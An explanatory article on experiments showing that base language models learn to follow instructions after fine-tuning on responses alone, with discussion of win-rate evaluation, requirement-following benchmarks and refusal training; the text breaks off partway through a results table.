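# Instruction following from training on responses alone or on a single domain

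## What instruction following is and how it is normally taught

A language model follows instructions when it answers a request instead of just continuing the text. Chat assistants depend on this behaviour, and developers normally teach it by further training a model on many requests paired with good answers. Since 2024, experiments have found much of the same behaviour after training that looks far less suitable. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained some models on answers with the requests removed and others on narrow material such as poems or maths problems. Most of the resulting models still answered ordinary requests. How surprising this is depends on what the normal training teaches and how researchers score the results.

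### What a base model does with a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no further training is called a base model.

To a base model, the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" is the start of a document that could continue in many ways. The document could be a list of similar requests, with "Give me a recipe for cake" as the next line, an example from Hewitt and colleagues. It could also be a forum post in which the writer goes on to describe a dinner party. A recipe could follow too, but next-token prediction doesn't favor it just because it answers the request. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander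 and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual outcomes: the model repeats the question, adds further questions, supplies more background to the question, or answers it incoherently or unhelpfully.

Base models rarely give usable answers to instructions. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) had human evaluators rate four base models' responses to 805 test instructions. The evaluators judged unacceptable 94% of the responses from each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 96% from Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 99% from Gemma-2-2B (the number before the "B" is the approximate number of parameters in billions). Lack of knowledge does not explain these results, since the untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 59.8% of a version that An and colleagues had trained to follow instructions.

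### Instruction tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that trains the model to produce responses given the instructions they answer, across a broad range of requests. After instruction tuning, the model answers the tiramisu request with a list of ingredients and some steps, then stops.

To train this way, developers have to mark where the request ends and the answer begins. They do this with a chat template, a set of fixed tags around the text. The template used by Hewitt and colleagues contains, in order, a special start token, a user tag, the instruction, an assistant tag, the response, and an end-of-sequence token. When someone later uses the model, the software fills in the template up to and including the assistant tag, and the model generates from there.

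A model stops generating text when it produces the end-of-sequence token. According to Stanford NLP's *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, a plain-language account of the same experiments, base models tend to run on because this token rarely becomes the most probable choice early enough. Some developers add their own stopping token, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did in *LIMA* in case the existing token had picked up some other meaning during pretraining.

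The training objective is short:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The dataset holds k pairs, and pair i consists of an instruction x<sub>i</sub> and its response y<sub>i</sub>. The term p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response given the instruction. Taking the negative logarithm turns this probability into a loss, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. L(θ) is the average loss per pair, and the goal of training is to make it as small as possible.

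The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the instruction and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so each token of the reference answer adds its own term to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on the reference tokens to which the model gave low probability. For a base model that predicts another request after the first one, these include the opening words of a recipe.

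Instruction tuning computes this loss on response tokens only. An and colleagues write the same objective over all the tokens of a training example and multiply each term by an indicator that equals 1 if the token belongs to the response and 0 otherwise. The model still receives the instruction as context, but the loss does not train it to write instructions.

Each instruction-response pair contains two kinds of information. It shows what responses look like in general, including that they are complete and orderly, have a certain tone, and end at some point. The probabilities a model gives to different strings as responses, whatever the instruction, are its response distribution, p(y). The pair also shows that this response belongs to this instruction, so a request about tiramisu should get a response about tiramisu, not about planting trees. This link between instructions and responses is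 the instruction-response mapping. Instruction tuning trains the conditional probability p(y | x), where x is the instruction and y the response, so it supplies both kinds of information together. We therefore can't tell from its success which kind the base model was missing.

Commercial assistants usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train the model on judgments of which answers people prefer. The comparisons below concern instruction tuning alone unless stated otherwise.

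### Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA

Three public datasets recur in this research, and they differ in who wrote the answers as much as in size.

Alpaca is a dataset of 52,000 instruction-response pairs, nearly all machine-made. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023, *Alpaca*) started with 175 pairs written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate similar instructions and responses to them. This cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the dataset took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. The tuned model made factual errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. An and colleagues use a cleaned version of the dataset with responses from GPT-4, a stronger model, so "Alpaca" can refer to datasets with different responses.

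Dolly has 15,000 pairs written by people. Willison reports in *Free Dolly* that the software company Databricks recruited about 5,000 of its employees to write them. Databricks released the pairs under an open licence.

LIMA is a small dataset of 1,000 prompt-and-response pairs that Zhou and colleagues carefully selected or wrote. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange (half on science and technology), 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 story or poem prompts with replies from Reddit. Another 50 pairs came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long, or written in the first person. Hewitt and colleagues count 1,030 training examples in the dataset, and the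 difference matches the 30 hand-made dialogues that Zhou and colleagues added in one experiment.

Estimates of how much data instruction following needs also fell over this period. Earlier efforts had assembled datasets with millions of examples. In March 2023, Alpaca showed that 52,000 pairs could make a small model respond to a wide range of requests. Two months later, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 65-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's 1,000 pairs and another on Alpaca's 52,000, and human raters more often preferred the answers of the model trained on LIMA. Since the base model was the same, the difference must come from the fine-tuning, probably from the care that went into the smaller set. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis based on this result, roughly the idea that fine-tuning teaches a format for knowledge the model already has.

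By the end of the year, Lin and colleagues were prompting base models instead of fine-tuning them. They placed a general description of an assistant and three worked examples before each request, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, slightly below the 4.46 of Vicuna, which other developers had fine-tuned from it. The prompt therefore worked better on the stronger base model, and Lin and colleagues suggest that tuning may still be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

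### How to read a win rate

Most results in this field are win rates on AlpacaEval, an automatic test with 805 instructions typical of what users ask a chat assistant. The model under test and an opponent each answer every instruction. A judge model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all instructions, as a percentage. A model scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 30% against another, the other scores 70% against it.

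Judges of this kind favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, demonstrated how much with GPT-4 Turbo as both the tested model and the opponent. When they asked the tested copy to be concise, its win rate dropped to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible it rose to 64.3%. They corrected for this with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

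$$\text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{length}}}{\text{std}(\Delta_{\text{length}})}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

The subscript m stands for the tested model and b for the opponent. The θs here are ratings of the two models, not the parameters in the training objective. The length term is based on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation, and the tanh function makes each additional increase in length count for less. In the last term, γ<sub>x</sub> is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψs measure how strongly difficulty affects each model. Dubois and colleagues fit the expression to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the resulting predictions. This average estimates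 the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

After this correction, the same change of prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Controlling for length matters especially for base models and models with unusual training, because their outputs can easily run too long or stop too soon. It does not remove the judge's other biases, and Dubois and colleagues point out that the test consists of relatively simple instructions in English.

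AlpacaEval normally compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Hewitt and colleagues instead compare them with those of the same base model after instruction tuning on LIMA. This lets them measure how much worse a method is than ordinary instruction tuning, without deciding how good an answer must be to count as following an instruction. A win rate of 50% means that the judge finds the method as good as instruction tuning. The untuned Llama-2-7B has a win rate of 2.4%. After training on responses alone, the same model reaches 43.3%, not far below parity. Hewitt and colleagues observe that output like a base model's tends to score in the low single digits, while models with reasonable responses score higher, for example above 10%.

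These figures are win rates, not shares of correct answers. Two excellent models or two poor ones could produce a win rate of 43%, so readers need separate evidence of how good the opponent is. For example, when five of the original Alpaca model's developers compared it blind with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Dubois and colleagues report a win rate of only 5.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca against GPT-4 Turbo on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The two tests used different instructions and judges, but the main change was surely the opponent. A Llama-2-7B tuned on about a thousand examples is also a modest opponent, so a 43.3% win rate against it is little evidence of how the model would fare against a current assistant.

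### Three meanings of "following instructions"

In the weakest sense, a model follows instructions if it answers the prompt instead of continuing it. It responds to the tiramisu request with some kind of recipe, not with another request for cake. An and colleagues measure something close to this by asking evaluators whether each response is acceptable. The lower of their two passing grades allows an answer to miss minor requirements as long as it addresses the request and is useful.

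How well a response follows an instruction is a matter of degree. Two recipes may both be acceptable, but one may be clearer or more accurate. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that responses form a spectrum with no single boundary between following and not following. Win rates measure the quality of a model's responses relative to those of another model. A model can meet most prompts' requirements and still compare poorly with a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA met the requirements of 44 of the 50 prompts they examined by hand, but human raters generally preferred GPT-4's answers.

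In its most demanding sense, instruction following means meeting every stated requirement. One test prompt in An and colleagues' work asks for five open-ended questions on thermodynamics for a high school exam, each containing at least two keywords, with those keywords in brackets after the question and separated by a semicolon. A response can contain five good questions and still put the keywords in the wrong place. InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 such instructions, splits each into separate requirements and measures the proportion a model satisfies. After ordinary instruction tuning on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B satisfied only 77% of the requirements in InFoBench, while evaluators accepted 99% of its answers to the simpler AlpacaEval instructions.

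## Training on responses without instructions

Response tuning trains a base model on the same responses as instruction tuning but removes the instructions. The model can still learn what responses look like, but the data no longer show which request each response answers. If a base model had to learn the mapping from instructions to responses during fine-tuning, response tuning would leave it unable to answer ordinary requests.

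According to the plain-language account by Hewitt and colleagues, the experiment of training on responses alone was a side product of another project, in which removing the instructions was the extreme case of making them worse. Hewitt ran it to make sure that it did not work, and expected to get a nonsense model.

### What the model trains on

One of LIMA's examples is a question about the drawbacks of planting trees to offset carbon emissions. Both methods arrange the training text in the same order, and only the slot for the instruction differs:

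| Part of the training text | Instruction tuning | Response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | present | present |
| User tag | present | present |
| Instruction | "What are the major concerns about planting trees to create carbon offsets?" | empty |
| Assistant tag | present | present |
| Response | a list of concerns about tree-planting schemes | the same list |
| End-of-sequence token | present | present |

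Hewitt and colleagues used this version. An and colleagues also drop the user tag, so their training text has no marker for where a request would go.

The training objective changes in one place. The empty string, written ∅ here, replaces the instruction:

$$L_{\text{RT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid \varnothing)$$

The model still learns to produce text that reads like an answer and then to stop, but the instruction x<sub>i</sub> no longer appears in the formula. Training estimates the response distribution p(y), not the conditional distribution p(y | x). At test time the slot holds a real instruction, and the model generates from p(y | x) even though no training example paired an instruction with a response.

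The objective does not determine how the model behaves in that situation. A model that ignored the instruction slot could reach the lowest possible loss, and so could a model that answers the request. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, the first model would write a LIMA-style response on a random subject, such as carbon offsets.

An idealised case shows how much instructions can reduce the loss. Suppose a model has memorised all 1,030 LIMA responses. Without instructions, the best it can do is give each response a probability of 1/1,030, for a loss of ln 1,030, or about 6.9 per response. With instructions, it could give the right response a probability of 1, for a loss of zero. The difference is the same as the loss on ten tokens to which the model gave probability 0.5. It is the only part of the loss that depends on what the user asked, and it is a small part of the loss on a response of several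 hundred tokens.

Response tuning removes the instruction from the input, whereas instruction tuning typically keeps it there and computes the loss only on response tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes this loss restriction as the most common choice, and compares it with other weightings of prompt and response tokens in an experiment with 525 fine-tuned models.

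### A comparison with instruction-tuned twins

Hewitt and colleagues trained two versions of each base model on LIMA, one with the instructions and one without, and had the AlpacaEval judge compare their answers. Both versions trained on the same responses, so differences in the tone or quality of the training text cannot explain the outcome.

The experiments used two base models because some developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, and a model pretrained on such data would not be learning to follow instructions from responses alone. Llama-2-7B is the stronger of the two, but its developers have not guaranteed that its pretraining data was free of instruction data. The developers of OLMo-7B-Feb2024 did not intentionally include any instruction-tuning data.

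Hewitt and colleagues trained each model briefly, adjusting all its parameters in batches of 64 examples, so one pass through LIMA's 1,030 examples took about 16 updates. For each method they tried 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 passes, or about 80 to 320 updates. They chose among these settings by comparing each candidate model's responses with GPT-3.5-turbo's on a separate validation set of 56 instructions, written partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. They ran the 805 AlpacaEval instructions only after fixing the settings.

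Response tuning did use a little information from instructions, because Hewitt and colleagues used a validation set to pick the number of training passes that produced the best answers to real requests. But a choice among five settings conveys very little information, and it could not have taught the model which answer belongs to which of 805 new instructions. They selected the number of passes for the instruction-tuned models in the same way.

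All the models generated their answers by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. This makes the test stricter in one respect, because an answer appears only if each of its tokens is the most probable at that step. Sampling tokens at random may occasionally produce an answer to which the model assigns low probability.

The results below are means and standard deviations over five training runs. The third row for each base model comes from one of the two control experiments discussed later.

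| Base model | Training | Win rate against instruction tuning | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 2.4% | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | response tuning | 43.3% | 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | response tuning, neutral tags | 41.8% | 0.84 |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | none | 4.7% | 0.57 |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | response tuning | 43.7% | 1.7 |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | response tuning, restatements removed | 43.3% | 5.3 |

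A model that ignored its instructions would have lost nearly every comparison, because even a well-written list of concerns about carbon offsets doesn't answer a question about kickball. Win rates of about 43% therefore rule out both a model that ignores instructions, which the objective would have allowed, and one that writes nonsense, which Hewitt expected.

The instructions still make a difference. For Llama-2-7B, the response-tuned models fall 6.7 points short of parity, about six times the standard deviation between runs, and for OLMo the shortfall is almost four times the standard deviation. Instruction tuning is better, then, and chance variation between training runs is not a plausible reason. But the shortfall is small beside the 40 points or so that separate response tuning from no training at all. (The caption of an appendix table in the paper gives a win rate of 36% for OLMo.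 The main results and the text both have 43.7%, so the caption is probably a leftover from an earlier draft.)

### Human ratings with four other base models

An and colleagues started from the hypothesis that pretraining already enables a model to understand and address instructions, because a large corpus contains so many kinds of task. They devised response tuning to test this. Their paper came out as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, in November 2025.

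Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 were each trained on only the responses from Alpaca, Dolly or LIMA. These datasets have little in common except that their texts answer requests, so using all three helps test whether response tuning works only with data as carefully chosen as LIMA's.

Human evaluators accepted 97% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers after it was trained on the Alpaca responses alone, 99% after it was trained on the full instruction-response pairs, and about 5% without fine-tuning. Over the 805 test instructions, training on responses alone produced roughly 16 fewer acceptable answers than training on the pairs, and more than 700 more than no fine-tuning.

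These figures are compatible with a win rate of 43%, although they look much more favourable. Two models whose answers are nearly all acceptable can easily score 43% and 57% in a head-to-head comparison, because small differences in quality also affect which answer is preferred.

Acceptability ratings don't depend on an opponent, so they address a possibility that the win rates leave open, that the response-tuned Llama-2-7B might come close to its instruction-tuned counterpart because both are poor. They also remove the worry that response tuning succeeds only according to an automatic judge. But instruction tuning would have to beat a score of 99%, and the rating could hardly reveal a large advantage for it among the acceptable answers. An and colleagues do find that response-tuned models miss more of the stated requirements when an instruction contains several.

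An and colleagues got similar results with JustEval, a finer-grained automatic measure that Lin and colleagues had used to score answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. From the evaluations together, An and colleagues conclude that response-tuned models respond to a wide range of instructions much as instruction-tuned ones do. They also show that a model can learn to refuse unsafe requests from responses alone.

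Two teams obtained the result with six base models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model or dataset. Their methods also differ. One keeps the user tag, so fine-tuning still shows the model a template with an empty slot, and the model might learn something about that slot. An and colleagues removed the slot and its tag, and the models still answered.

### Whether the tags carry the meaning

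The other tag remains in both versions, which suggests a rival explanation. The template labels the two sides of a conversation "user" and "assistant". Pretraining text contains many conversations in which an assistant answers a user, so the labels alone could make an answer the likely continuation. The template would then do what the instructions do in ordinary training.

According to the plain-language account by Hewitt and colleagues, untuned base models given the labels "user" and "assistant" mostly responded with further questions or more formatting tags. This counts against the simplest form of the idea, that the labels alone make a model act as an assistant. But the labels might still matter in combination with training. After a few hundred updates on text that follows the assistant tag, a model might connect the tag with what it has already learned about assistants, including that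 they answer what the user has just asked.

Hewitt and colleagues tested this by replacing the two words in the tags with the letters A and B. They repeated the entire Llama-2-7B experiment, including choosing the number of passes, and again averaged over five pairs of training runs. The win rate was 41.8%, compared with 43.3% for the original tags. The 1.5-point difference is only slightly larger than the standard deviations of the two results. They acknowledge that the meaning of the words may help somewhat. That meaning can account for very little of the rise from 2.4%.

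Neutral letters remove the meaning of the labels but keep the layout of two labelled parts, which is also found in the interviews, question-and-answer lists and scripts in a base model's pretraining data. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that this layout helps the model treat the first part as something to be answered. That tendency would still come from pretraining, since fine-tuning on responses contains no example of one part answering another. The control also covered only Llama-2-7B, the model whose pretraining data are less well known.

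### Whether the answers restate the question

The second rival explanation is that some responses effectively contain the missing instruction, because people often begin an answer by rephrasing the question. The LIMA response about planting trees, for example, opens by announcing some common concerns about using such projects to create carbon offsets, which is very nearly the question that was left out of training. A model trained on such responses could learn to answer a question after restating it, and at test time it could restate the user's request and then answer it.

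Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 flag the LIMA responses that start by rephrasing the instruction. It flagged 99 of the 1,030, just under 10%. GPT-4 then rewrote those 99 without their openings, so the tree-planting response starts with its first bullet point. Hewitt and colleagues looked over some of the decisions and rewrites and found them reasonable, but they don't claim that every restatement is gone. They trained OLMo-7B-Feb2024 on the altered dataset both with and without instructions, using the same settings as before.

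Response tuning won 43.3% of the time, against 43.7% with the original responses. The averages are almost identical, but the standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 5.3, which Hewitt and colleagues note but don't explain. With five runs, the standard error of the average is about 2.4 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a fall of several points, but not a fall to anywhere near the base model's 4.7%, so restatements at the start of responses are not the main reason response tuning works.

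The rewriting also leaves much information about the question in the rest of the answer. Another LIMA question is about how immersion helps people learn a language, and its original response opened with a sentence introducing a few reasons. Without that sentence, the response begins with the observation that learners encounter the language more often, and most readers could still roughly guess the question. This is hard to avoid, since an answer that gave no hint of its question would usually be a bad answer.

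Even so, such hints cannot replace the missing instructions. Suppose the model has learned from hundreds of responses that a mention of immersion is followed by reasons why it works. To use this for a new request, it must first produce an opening that fits the request, which requires using the text in the instruction slot. That slot was empty in every training example, so training on responses can teach what follows a suitable opening, but the model must get from the request to the opening using what it learned in pretraining. Consistent with this, Hewitt and colleagues found that untuned models usually give an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction.

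An and colleagues trained on news articles to examine whether the training texts need to be answers at all, which neither control tests.

### Sample responses in a prompt

A few hundred fine-tuning updates might build some of the instruction-response mapping in some way nobody has thought of. An and colleagues also tried using responses without instructions and without any training, so their evidence from that test doesn't depend on parameter updates.

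An and colleagues adapted URIAL, Lin and colleagues' prompt with three worked examples. Their version, URIAL-R, shows only the sample responses, followed by the user's instruction, and the base model continues the text. This applies the idea of response tuning to the prompt, since the samples show what a response looks like without pairing it with an instruction.

An and colleagues report that their observations also hold when untuned models are given examples in the prompt. Without any examples, these models rarely gave an acceptable answer. With only sample responses in the prompt, they could address a wide range of instructions. The results were similar to those from prompts with complete instruction-response pairs, just as response tuning gives results similar to instruction tuning. Models evidently do not need examples of complete pairs to answer a request rather than continue it.

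The URIAL-R prompt does not change the base model's parameters, so the mapping from a new instruction to its answer was already in the model. The samples in the prompt only make the model more likely to use it. Fine-tuning could in principle work differently, but if it built the mapping from scratch, the prompt's success would be a coincidence.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the prompt. A sample response can reveal its question just as a training response can, so the objection about restatements applies here too. Lin and colleagues' results with the full prompt also suggest that how well prompting works depends on the strength of the base model. A weaker model might need to be trained on responses where a stronger one needs only to see a few of them.

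### Damaged instructions and newer models

Several experiments keep the instructions but make them worse, and Hewitt came upon response tuning this way. Hewitt and colleagues regard a 2023 study by Kung and Peng as the closest to their own. Kung and Peng started with training prompts that contained a task description and a worked example, then removed one or the other. Performance fell less than expected in both cases. But the remaining part still gave the model some information about the task, so this was a milder test than replacing the prompt with an empty string.

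Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They combined Alpaca, Dolly and a third collection into 122,806 examples and damaged the instructions in six ways. They removed stop words, the small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", from some instructions, so "Translate the sentence into French" became "Translate sentence French". In others, they shuffled, deleted, replaced or misspelled about a quarter of the words, or inserted new ones. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, varying the share of damaged instructions from none to all.

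Damaging the instructions did little harm. The table gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on three tests with intact instructions: MMLU, Big-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | Big-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| All instructions intact | 65.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| All instructions damaged | 66.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |

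Alajrami and colleagues conclude that a model can benefit from instructions whose meaning is not fully preserved, and they question whether effective training always requires complete instructions. This agrees with the response-tuning results but supports them less than the size of the experiment suggests. Most of the damaged instructions remain understandable, so the training data still match responses to requests. The tests are also not very sensitive to instruction tuning. The untuned model scores about as well as either tuned version, so damaging the instructions can't change the scores much.

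*Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) uses similar terms for a different method. It adapts models that have already been instruction-tuned to medical images by training them on images and their descriptions, without written instructions. The method is useful where hospitals have reports but no question-and-answer data. However, it has to preserve the models' existing ability to follow instructions, so it doesn't test whether a base model can acquire that ability from responses.

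The two studies of response tuning used base models from 2023 and 2024 with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment on a newer base model would be simple, since it takes a thousand responses and a few hundred updates, but a success would be harder to interpret. Hewitt and colleagues observe that including instruction data in pretraining is becoming common, and a base model trained this way has already seen requests paired with their answers. Response tuning would probably work well on such a model, but we would learn little from the result about what a model learns from ordinary text. An older and weaker model with documented pretraining data, such as OLMo-7B-Feb2024, remains more informative for that purpose.

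## What response-only models do worse

Response-tuned models answer most ordinary requests acceptably, but they lose to their instruction-tuned counterparts more often than they win. The difference must come from what the missing instructions would have taught. Instruction-response pairs show how the details of a request affect the answer. For example, a request for three examples gets three, and a request for help with a crime gets a refusal. Training on responses alone includes the same answers without the requests that led to them. We therefore expect response-tuned models to miss detailed requirements more often, and to be worse at choosing the form of an answer and deciding when to refuse.

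### Counting the requirements a response meets

A rating of a whole answer can easily hide a missed detail. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary must follow the reviews. *InFoBench* turns this into eight questions, including whether each review is one sentence long. If one review has two sentences, the answer to that question is "no", but the model can still get credit for the other seven.

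The score is the proportion of requirements that a model meets over the whole benchmark, called the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR):

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_{i} m_i}$$

Here m<sub>i</sub> is the number of requirements in instruction i, and r<sub>i,j</sub> is 1 if the response meets requirement j and 0 if it doesn't. The 500 instructions contain 2,250 requirements. More than two thirds of these belong to the 248 harder instructions, which have about six requirements each, so the score depends mainly on them. Qin and colleagues use GPT-4 to answer the questions. In a check on 50 instructions, its answers agreed with those of human experts 89% of the time.

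An and colleagues ran this benchmark on four base models before and after training on Alpaca. The last column gives response tuning's improvement over the untuned model as a share of instruction tuning's improvement.

| Base model | Untuned | Response tuning | Instruction tuning | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 90% |
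| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 83% |

Most of the improvement therefore doesn't need instructions in the training data. The untuned models score higher than one might expect, given that human evaluators almost always reject their answers. A likely reason is that some requirements concern only the topic, so text on the right topic can meet them without answering the request.

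The remaining gap of 4 to 8 points is consistent across the four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 180 of the 2,250 requirements, and the response-tuned model misses about a third more requirements than the instruction-tuned one. The gap matters because users usually want all their requirements met at once. If a model met each of six requirements independently, it would meet all six 21% of the time at a rate of 0.77 per requirement, but only 11% of the time at 0.69. Real errors are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative, but small differences per requirement add up in long instructions. For comparison, Qin and colleagues measured 78% for Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and 89% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

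The response-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B met fewer requirements on InFoBench than the instruction-tuned version, but damage to its knowledge or reasoning probably does not explain the gap. An and colleagues also gave the models six standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning, on which the response-tuned version averaged 61.1 and the instruction-tuned version 60.5. The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B is less clear. It scored 43.6 on school mathematics problems after response tuning and 51.0 after instruction tuning, so weaker general ability may explain part of its larger gap.

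### Right content, wrong form

The thermodynamics prompt mentioned earlier provides an example of a missed requirement. It asks for exam questions, each followed by its keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons.

The response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B writes sensible questions on the right subject. But its first question begins with "[Heat, Temperature, Expansion]", when the keywords should come after the question and be separated by semicolons. The model also tells the student to give a brief explanation and an example, which the prompt did not request. The instruction-tuned version ends its first question with "[temperature; pressure]". An and colleagues judge that it captures the requirements exactly, which is slightly generous because the question mark comes after the brackets. Another of its keyword pairs, "heat; transfer", splits a single term.

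The response-tuned model clearly used the instruction, since a list of exam questions would not normally include bracketed keywords, but it did not follow the requested order or punctuation. This fits the difference in training. In instruction tuning, a request for semicolons helps the model predict the semicolons in the reference answer, so using that part of the request lowers the loss. Response tuning leaves out the request, so it can't reward the model for using it.

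Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning changes how models process requests internally. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which instruction tuning adjusted a model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, to capture relationships relevant to the instruction. The study looked at ordinary instruction tuning, so it only suggests where the difference from response tuning might lie.

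Some differences are in formatting that the user never asked for. In an example from An and colleagues, a prompt asked about common topics in computer science job interviews. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answered with a numbered list, the response-tuned one answered in running prose, and the automatic judge preferred the list. Both models had seen lists and prose in Alpaca's responses, but only the instruction-tuned model had seen which requests usually get a list. An and colleagues report only occasional cases like this among the comparisons that response tuning lost, so formatting probably explains only some of the losses.

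Another example from An and colleagues may matter more to users. The prompt is a request for three Japanese street foods and the most iconic of them. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B picks takoyaki, a ball-shaped octopus snack. The response-tuned version describes three suitable foods but never picks the most iconic. It calls two of them well known and beloved, and describes the third as holding a special place in many people's hearts. An and colleagues count both responses as adequate, even though the second leaves part of the request unanswered.

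Response-tuned models sometimes get the details right. After response tuning, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a small neural network in Python with the required number of layers, names for three arguments and mathematical functions. Its code was almost identical to that of the instruction-tuned version. A few chosen examples don't show which kinds of requirement cause the most trouble, and neither does the overall DRFR, which combines them. The chat models that Qin and colleagues tested did best on content and style, and worst on numbers and linguistic constraints such as grammar or dialect.

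GPT-4 also rated the ordinary answers of response-only models slightly lower. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-8B trained only on Alpaca's responses scored 0.11 lower for clarity, 0.26 lower for helpfulness and depth, and 0.34 lower for engagement than when it was trained on the instructions too.

### Refusing requests without having seen any

Refusals are a stricter test of whether a response-tuned model understands a request. An and colleagues took 1,000 responses from each of Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA and added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from an existing safety dataset. The refusals state a reason or a policy, such as the importance of respecting all creatures in a refusal to help with violence towards animals. The training data for the instruction-tuned models also included the unsafe requests that had prompted the refusals, while the data for the response-tuned models left them out.

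Response-only training data contain refusals without the requests that prompted them, so a model can easily learn to write a refusal but has no examples of when to refuse. The models in this experiment decode greedily, so a model that ignored the request would produce the same output every time and refuse either everything or nothing. To refuse the right requests, the model has to recognise that a new request falls under a policy it has seen only in refusals. The refusals help because they often name the kind of request being declined, but the model still has to match the wording of a new request to that description without having seen any examples of such matches.

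A model could also take a shortcut and refuse any request that contains an alarming word. To test for this, An and colleagues used XSTest, a dataset of unsafe requests and harmless ones with similar wording. A harmless one might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. They measured refusals of unsafe requests on XSTest and three other datasets, and false refusals on the harmless part of XSTest. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, classified the responses. Difficult cases included answers that open with a warning and then comply, and answers that decline by offering an alternative. On 120 test examples, half of them difficult cases like these, this classifier was right 98% of the time.

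The table gives the results with 500 added refusals for the three larger base models. The rates for unsafe requests are averages over the four datasets.

| Base model and responses | Unsafe requests refused: response tuning | Unsafe requests refused: instruction tuning | Harmless requests refused: response tuning | Harmless requests refused: instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 88% | 92% | 32% | 28% |
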